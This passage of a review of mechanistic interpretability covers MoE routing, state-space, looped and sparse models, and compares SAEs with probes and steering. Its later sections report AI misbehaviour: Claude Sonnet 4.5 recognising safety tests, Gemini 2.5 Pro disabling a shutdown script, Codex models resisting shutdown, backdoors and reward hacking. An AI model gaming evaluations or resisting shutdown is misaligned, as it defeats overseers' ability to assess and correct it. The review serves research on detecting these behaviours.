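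Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They replaced active experts with inactive ones at up to three layers and recorded the change in the logit difference between two answers to a multiple-choice question. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, which had nearly removed the error for indirect objects in ordinary Transformers, was off by 0.055 logits on Qwen, about half the average effect, and by 0.12 on Gemma, or 30%.

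When the researchers kept later layers on their original experts, these errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. Going from five steps to twenty barely reduced them while the routers were free to respond. The average effect kept over 90% of its size, so the estimates did not improve just because there was less to predict. The remaining 10% or so does not measure how much of the effect rerouting causes, because rerouting can raise the logit difference on one question and lower it on another.

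Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that uses recorded router scores and expert outputs to estimate each effect twice, once with later experts free to change and once with them fixed. It adds the difference between the two to a gradient estimate, which reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and 22–47% on Gemma, depending on the questions. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the interventions.

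Researchers who patch these models directly can use several controls:

- They can run every patch with later routers free and again with later experts fixed, and report both effects.
- They can force the new experts to run without the patch. In the example this gives 0.8 + 2.6 = 3.4, an effect of 1.0. If the two separate effects don't add up to the total, the patch and the rerouting interact.
- They can report how much the choice of experts changed. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Replacing one expert out of eight gives 1 − 7/9, or 0.22.
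- They can apply a random patch of the same size, to find out whether any disturbance would have rerouted the token.

Fixing the experts may give an expert an input that the router would never have sent it, a drawback that ablation shares.

The last control matters because changing the routing alone can affect what a model concludes. *RouteVerify* (2026) transplanted routing choices between runs in which a model judged a step of reasoning. Doing this at all layers shifted the judgement in all nine mixture-of-experts models tested, by more than the size of the disturbance could explain. But the effect was not specific to the matching run, so it is not evidence that the routing encodes whether the step is correct.

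Researchers can also hold the routing fixed and test which expert within a layer matters. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restored parts of one layer's clean output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference between the true answer and a false one by 0.90. Restoring a single expert in that layer raised it by 0.46, far more than restoring one of the other active experts did on average. In Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight experts, restoring the most promising single expert helped less than restoring the other active one, but restoring the pair the router chose helped more than restoring random pairs.

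A layer can therefore pass a patching test without any one expert being responsible. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's 128 smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but the models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test that idea. The results also don't predict what would happen if a developer deleted Qwen's expert, because the router would then choose a substitute.

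### Implicit attention in state-space models

Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, do not store a key and a value for every earlier token. Each layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it when a token arrives. With one number per state, a simplified Mamba layer computes

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t,  y_t = c_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The number a_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, b_t how strongly it writes the new input, and c_t how it reads the result. In Mamba all three depend on the current token. Substituting the first equation into itself gives, for the third token,

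y₃ = c₃b₃x₃ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁

The factor in front of each input acts as an attention weight. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) used this rewriting to draw attention maps for Mamba. If every a is 0.5 and every b and c is 1, the third token gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the three inputs. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights don't have to sum to one, and some can be negative.

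The weights also don't show why a token has little influence. Suppose the second token sets a₂ to 0.1 instead of 0.5. This erases most of the first token's contribution, for the third token and for every later one. The weight of the first token falls from 0.25 to 0.05, but the map shows only that the third token makes little use of the first. An attention layer would still store the first token's key and value, and a later head could read them.

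The first version of Mamba also produces far more maps than anyone can look at. It has one for each channel of each layer, about a thousand times as many as a Transformer, which has one for each head. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and 1,024 channels per layer produces roughly 49,000 maps per prompt.

The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are also not separate tokens, because Mamba mixes each token with its neighbours and applies the nonlinear function SiLU before the state update. If two neighbouring tokens contribute 1 and −1, the contributions cancel and the output is SiLU(0) = 0. Applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the separate results don't add up to what the layer computed.

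In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) accept this error as an approximation and combine the channels into one score for each pair of tokens. They tested the scores on copying, where each output token has one known source. The table gives average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every true pair above every false one.

| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention maps | 0.36 | 0.49 |
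| MambaLRP | 0.22 | Not defined |
| LaTIM, best variant | 0.47 | 0.86 |

LaTIM works well on Mamba-2 but rather poorly on Mamba-1, even on this simple task. Pitorro and Treviso can make the decomposition exact by removing SiLU from the design, and task performance stays similar, but this requires training a new model.

MambaLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that LRP needed changes to handle Mamba's SiLU activation, its state update and the gate that multiplies the update's output.

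Patching also has to be adapted to the architecture. In a Transformer, replacing the vector at one position changes what later tokens can read from that position, whereas replacing a Mamba layer's state at one position replaces its summary of everything so far. To test what a single token contributes, researchers would have to patch only the term that the token writes to the state, b_t x_t, and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

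### Tools that carried over to recurrent models

Methods that work on the residual stream have transferred better to other architectures than attention maps have. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose found that most of the methods they tried on Mamba and RWKV worked, including steering and a trained version of the logit lens. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues reported that patching pointed to middle layers at the last token of a fact's subject, much as in GPT models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba models performed consistently better on its tests when steered through a small part of their activation space.

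Sparse autoencoders also seem to find similar features in different architectures. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched each feature of a Mamba model to the most similar one in Pythia, a Transformer, and found near-complete alignment. It concludes that circuit analysis and causal tracing should transfer as well.

That conclusion goes too far. The paper acknowledges that a good match was easier to find because the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features and the Mamba dictionary had 12,288. Two models can also represent the same properties but compute them in different ways. Many features respond to particular tokens, and even Transformers with random parameters have such features.

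Several circuits can pass the same test in recurrent models too. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that causal localisation is not unique in Mamba-2.

### Hybrid, looped and diffusion models

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with state-space layers, so information about an earlier token, such as a name, can reach the answer through either kind of layer. Blocking every attention head from reading the name may have no effect because the state-space layers have already carried it forward. Researchers have to block both routes together before concluding that the model doesn't need the name.

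Implicit attention allows Mamba layers to be described with token-to-token weights, as attention layers are. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), a paper on hybrid models for video, derives such weights for Mamba-2. However, a weight of 0.5 means different things in the two kinds of layer, because attention weights always sum to 1 and Mamba weights can have any sum. Comparing the vectors that each token contributes would avoid this problem.

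Looped models reuse layers. *LoopCD* (2026) describes one of them, Huginn, as two layers, then a block of four layers that runs 32 times, then two more layers. The model has the parameters of eight layers but performs the computation of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Each attention head in the block therefore runs 32 times with the same weights. Setting those weights to zero removes the head from all 32 passes, so to learn what it does on the tenth pass, a researcher has to intervene on that pass alone.

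*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a cycle, in which the activations after each layer of the repeated block are nearly the same from one pass to the next. Within each pass, these models go through the stages that an ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. This could make a looped model easier to explain, since one description might cover many passes. Looping also makes the shared layers harder to change without harming the model. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), swapping a single layer did considerably more damage to a model that ran four layers six times than to the other models tested.

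Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the lens to Huginn and to Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, and treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer. In both models they found a band of concepts that the lens could read and that affected the output, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had found in Claude. But Ouro rebuilds these concepts in every loop, and the lens's matrices could not carry them from one loop to the next. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the second loop alone would fail if the third loop worked out "spider" again. To change Ouro's answer, Wang and Reid had to repeat the swap in every remaining loop.

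People hope these loops contain readable reasoning steps, which would partly make up for the reasoning a model doesn't write down. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought is mixed and depends on depth.

Diffusion language models depart furthest from the setting that most methods assume. A typical one starts with a row of blanks and fills several at each step, using the text on both sides, so researchers have no single next token whose logit they can trace. Suppose a model considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely to fill two blanks. If it fills both in one step, choosing each word separately, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Explaining only why it chose "Angeles" would not explain the mistake, which comes from filling both blanks at once.

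A patch can also change the order in which the model fills in the blanks, which then affects the words it chooses. This resembles rerouting in a mixture of experts and needs the same control, one run with the order free to change and one with it fixed. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to these models, a natural starting point, but a list of features doesn't explain how the model builds a text over many steps.

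### Weight-sparse Transformers

Some researchers design models to suit the interpretability tools instead of adapting the tools to each new design. In the most thorough attempt so far, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained Transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero.

After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which the researchers call channels. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep each concept in few places.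 The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each removed part at its average value over ordinary training text. The remaining circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that performed equally well on general text.

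The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, copies it to the last token and so produces the matching mark.

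Together, these parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses about a fifth of them.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should fail on long nested lists, which would be hard to guess without knowing the circuit. The full model did fail on them with nothing ablated, and so did dense models of similar ability. Most published circuits have not been tested this way on an intact model.

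Gao and colleagues picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each by hand. The bracket circuit was already much messier than the first. Its parts have 283 connections, and the explanation leaves out neurons and channels with another 1,217.

### Whether the small circuits are real

The pruning method optimizes circuits to be small and give good answers, but neither property guarantees that the full model works the same way. In February 2026, Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main result and showed how the pruning can go wrong. Most of its experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation.

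In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that continues sentences such as "when Rita left," with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. A good language model would not do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".

Another test used sentences about two people of opposite gender, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. A circuit can do this by detecting the first person's gender, or by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model can't have been relying on the second method, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and many of the successful runs found only the second method.

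Layer normalisation is part of the cause, because it amplifies whatever is left after an ablation, as it does in self-repair. Holding the normalisation scale at its full-model value made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training, and the evidence supports that distinction. The bracket circuit passed a test on the full model, so at least some of these circuits are real. But the sixteenfold difference in size depends on the pruning method, and nobody has yet shown that it holds under a stricter one.

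Separate evidence suggests that sparse training makes a model easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can identify when a single weight matters. They removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied and checked whether the model's predictions recovered. They also tried the reverse, so that a description couldn't pass by applying almost everywhere. Of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model, 15% had descriptions that passed reliably. In a pair of models trained on the same simple stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The comparison within this pair is the fairest, but about nine in ten of the weights sampled from its sparse model remain unexplained.

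### Bridges to existing models

What researchers learn from a sparse model applies only to that model unless they can connect it to the model that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to do this with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of small maps before each attention and MLP layer. One map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation and output that stays close to the dense model's when a run starts in one model and switches to the other.

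They then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model. When they made the channel for the type of quotation mark look as it does after a single mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change, meant to make a line that starts with "return" look like one that starts with "while", had a smaller effect.

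These are two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model. A bridged model is a kind of replacement model, so it also has the problem of proxy fidelity. Training on mixed runs helps because the two models have to be interchangeable at every layer, but they could still differ within a layer.

### Sparse neurons and separate outputs

Other designs restrict attention or neurons instead of weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trains attention heads to read from fewer tokens, which simplifies the attention part of a circuit. *Sparse Transformer* uses a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight most active pass on a signal. Descriptions of its neurons written by language models identified passages where the neurons were active 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

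For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. In the most detailed example, removing the circuit's 11 neurons still left the right word with a fifth of its probability, so other neurons could partly replace them.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026) described the largest of the new designs here in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. In an ordinary mixture of experts, all the selected experts write to the same entries of the residual stream. In this design, each expert in a layer has one entry of its own, so no two can overwrite each other. Their 19-layer model has 274 million parameters and runs 38 of 768 tiny experts per layer for each token. They compared it with other models that were trained on the same 10 billion tokens and used nearly the same compute per token.

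| Model | Loss | Readability of single entries | Readability of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | Not given |

The readability score measures how much better a description fits its own entry than it fits other entries. The new model's entries score about as high as the features of an autoencoder trained on the dense model. The separation holds only within one layer, because attention and later layers can mix the entries again.

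Mankash and colleagues also took seven entries that were active on "A right angle is 90" and added their values while the model processed "A rectangle has four". The prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". This is weak evidence that the entries represent angles, because values that only promote the word "degrees" would have the same effect.

### Whether such designs can compete with ordinary models

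Weight-sparse models almost certainly can't match the efficiency of dense ones. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to do so, and estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. Much of the gap comes from the hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, so it processes scattered weights at about a sixteenth of the speed. Training also has to calculate gradients for the weights that are currently zero, because any of them might be among the largest after the next step.

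Better software would reduce the penalty. Widening a sparse model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits more readable, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The case for sparse neurons looks better at first. Across 35 small models, *Sparse Transformer* found that the loss followed a simple rule:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

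M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and widening the layers 2.3 times offsets this increase. The paper points out that mixtures of experts already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a matching increase in computation.

This comparison leaves out the computing needed to find the active neurons. The sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, whereas the router in a mixture of experts skips whole experts without calculating their neurons. The dense model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse layers need about four times as many multiplications, even if they skip every inactive neuron when computing their output. That is far less than a factor of 100, but the models were trained only on children's stories,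 and the rule may not hold for text that requires more knowledge.

The Mixture of Wide Experts avoids this drawback by using a router, and it slightly outperforms a dense model. However, its loss is 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary mixture of experts, which is the relevant comparison for a developer willing to use experts. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, is therefore about 22% higher. The ordinary model has a third more parameters and uses 3% more computing, which may explain part of the gap. A developer could also train an autoencoder on the dense model and get features that are nearly as readable, although they would not be components of the model itself.

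Interpretable designs could be useful without competing with leading models. Gao and colleagues propose training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that their circuits recur in larger dense models. Sparse and dense models share the failure on long lists, which is a small sign that this could work. Gao and colleagues also suggest bridging a sparse model to a leading one on a narrow range of text, such as conversations in which a model might deceive someone.

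The behaviours that matter most may not have small circuits in any architecture. In reply to leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper also acknowledges that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

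For designs that use routers, researchers don't yet know how the penalty in loss changes with model size. They could train the Mixture of Wide Experts and an ordinary mixture of experts at several sizes, with the same number of parameters and the same compute, and measure the gap in loss and how readable each model is. Developers might accept the gap in return for a model that is easier to inspect if it shrinks as the models grow, but if it stays at 0.2 or widens, these designs will probably remain research tools.

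## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods in practice

Making a model easier to inspect is worth a loss in performance only if inspecting it helps people do something they could not do as well by simpler means. An interpretability method is useful in this sense if it does a stated task better than the best method that ignores mechanisms:

usefulness = the method's score − the best alternative's score

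Some simpler methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, use only text. Others, such as linear probes and steering vectors, use activations but don't explain how the model produces them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change what the model does.

A true explanation of a model can be less useful in practice than a simpler method. Suppose a circuit correctly describes how a model recognises requests for weapons, and a filter based on it is right 95% of the time. If a probe is right 99% of the time, the probe is the better filter. Conversely, a steering vector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. An explanation can also lose its practical advantage when someone trains a better probe, even though the explanation is still true.

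### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), they tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They then evaluated the classifiers on similar prompts and on different kinds, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

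The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information that the probe needed.

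A method that performs worse on average can still be useful if people can tell in advance where it will do better. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best classifier, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus classifiers built on autoencoder features. They repeated this with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results.

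Detecting personal information may be an exception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which classifiers built on features seemed to outperform simpler methods at this task, though they did worse on English-only data.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for steering the models' output towards them. The 500 concepts came from the labels of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher value to a passage with the concept than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.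 The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
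| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection, so most of that failure came from the features' labels, but it did not improve steering. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov offered a reason in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input may have little effect on whether the model writes about that concept. Keeping only features that strongly affected the matching output improved steering two to three times. Even a threefold gain would raise the AxBench score to only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

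The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues found a similar problem with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a probe direction built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. Simple methods can therefore fail too, even when they seem to solve a closely related task.

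### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Probes, steering vectors and autoencoders all need training or examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether a model's own MLP neurons could serve the same purposes without either. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the tokens their outputs promote under the J-lens.

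The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Where labelled examples exist, a developer should train a classifier. Neurons look more promising for a new threat that nobody has collected examples of. But prompting a language model to classify a passage also requires no labelled examples, and prompting scored 0.929 for detection on AxBench, so neurons would have to beat that method. Neurons would need less extra compute, because the monitored model already calculates their activations. The steering result is a stronger argument for neurons, because they matched a trained method without any training, which saves the work of collecting data.

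### Finding behaviours that nobody has named

Autoencoders do better when researchers don't know what to look for. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but did worse than probes and steering vectors once researchers knew which concept they wanted.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in its reward system, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that a small part of the training data was obviously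 suspicious, so some of the successful searches amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. Each finetuned model had a backdoor, misbehaved broadly after narrow training (emergent misalignment) or had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data (subliminal learning). The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. It also suggested that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. If that is generally true, auditors could reuse neuron descriptions written for the original model, although they would still need the original model's weights to make the comparison.

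The same study examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Developers often judge these methods by whether the model now answers questions about it incorrectly, but they can't tell from a test score whether the model has lost a fact or merely fails to use it on the test questions. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, in some cases through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. This difference matters for unlearning because someone may find a way to recover the hidden knowledge.

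### The safety tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Evidence from inside a model has also changed how people interpret a safety evaluation. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to reduce this awareness:

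1. They recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".
2. They subtracted the second set from the first, which gave a direction for being in a test.
3. They subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it took the safety tests.

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, but this is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. The figure could be too low because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could be too high if the vector also contains something related to misbehaviour, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt but call an important confounder. Researchers could check for this by applying the vector where the model already believes the situation is real. If the model misbehaves more there too, the vector is doing something besides removing suspicion.

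Even so, because the model could recognise tests, the 0% result couldn't be treated as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The steering experiment gave Anthropic a way to investigate this, which would have been difficult with a text-only method. The obvious text-only method is to write more realistic tests, but the model can detect text written by language models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them.

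The method that succeeded, a steering vector, uses activations without explaining them. Autoencoder features did not beat it, although Google DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that the features would make such steering easier. Nanda also said in the talk that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering work had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behaviour without needing its activations. They wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models reportedly still resisted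 after the same clarification, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.

### Choosing problems by measurable payoff

These experiences led Google DeepMind's team to give up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had replaced it with what they call pragmatic interpretability. A project starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as finding out whether a model is scheming. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated.

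The team's main argument for this is its own work on autoencoders. For much of 2024, the researchers improved how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. They later concluded that they had learned little from this, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from a few experiments on practical tasks.

The team still explores ideas out of curiosity, but aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working. Much of the best evidence on circuits comes from toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 small. The team holds studies of these models to a higher standard because they may have quirks that don't appear in larger ones.

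Anthropic's interpretability team has made a related shift, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

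Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker alternative to interpretability. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If Gemini had been equally confused but had written nothing about it, reading its reasoning would not have explained its behavior.

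Simple methods that use activations may benefit most from this change. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to obtain a reward, and proposes using them for monitoring at scale. These probes work without an explanation of how the model decides to cheat.

The two laboratories use proxy tasks differently. Nanda, Engels and colleagues use them to guide research as it goes along. They say Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before then. Lindsey's team prefers to start with an interesting behaviour and try many tools until it understands what is happening.

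*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging everything against a baseline. It argues that interpretability research then has burdens that its competitors avoid, and that the surviving work is whatever raised the score, whether or not it produced understanding. This worry is fair when the score is detection accuracy, but weaker when the task is to predict something that only a correct explanation would imply. Nanda, Engels and colleagues count such predictions as proxy tasks, but they also warn against trusting a proxy too far. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

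### The case for full reverse-engineering

Defenders of the original goal of reverse-engineering models think partial tools will fail on cases nobody tested. Proxy tasks measure performance on problems researchers already know about, but safety also depends on problems they haven't discovered. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse-engineering would identify new safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

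In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the goal of understanding a model's mechanism. He argues that this understanding helps most when behaviour alone can't separate two hypotheses. For example, an honest model and a scheming one that is waiting for an opportunity may give the same answers on every test.

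In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by, if other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of concepts and has an independent 90% chance of detecting a covered concept each time it appears. The chance of missing a covered concept three times in a row is then 1 in 1,000. But the monitor never detects the other 10% of concepts, so its overall detection rate stays just under 90%. The rate is lower for dangerous concepts if they are unusual and therefore more likely to be among those it doesn't cover.

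Defenders of interpretability are right about this risk, but they have not shown that tools based on understanding the model handle unfamiliar cases better. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the ordinary probe handled unfamiliar prompts, and the more interpretable classifier did worse. A full mechanistic explanation might do better than a few autoencoder features, but nobody has one for a large model, so this remains untested.

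Supporters of basic research also argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and report that their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they argue that researchers already find basic science more appealing, so the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good on a practical problem.

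### The argument that no explanation is short enough

Critics go further and doubt that full reverse-engineering is possible in any helpful sense. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists understand such systems through their large-scale properties, as meteorologists do without tracing every molecule.
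2. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but people can work only with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could replace the model with something far smaller.
4. A shorter description leaves out edge cases, which are often where the risks are.
5. Years of research have produced almost no practical returns.
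6. The field should therefore shift resources to studying models from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons.

The first step rests on an analogy with the weather that holds only in part. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation and repeat a run with a single change, whereas nobody can record every molecule in the atmosphere or rerun yesterday's weather with one molecule changed. The analogy still gives a good reason to look for units larger than neurons, which much of the field already does.

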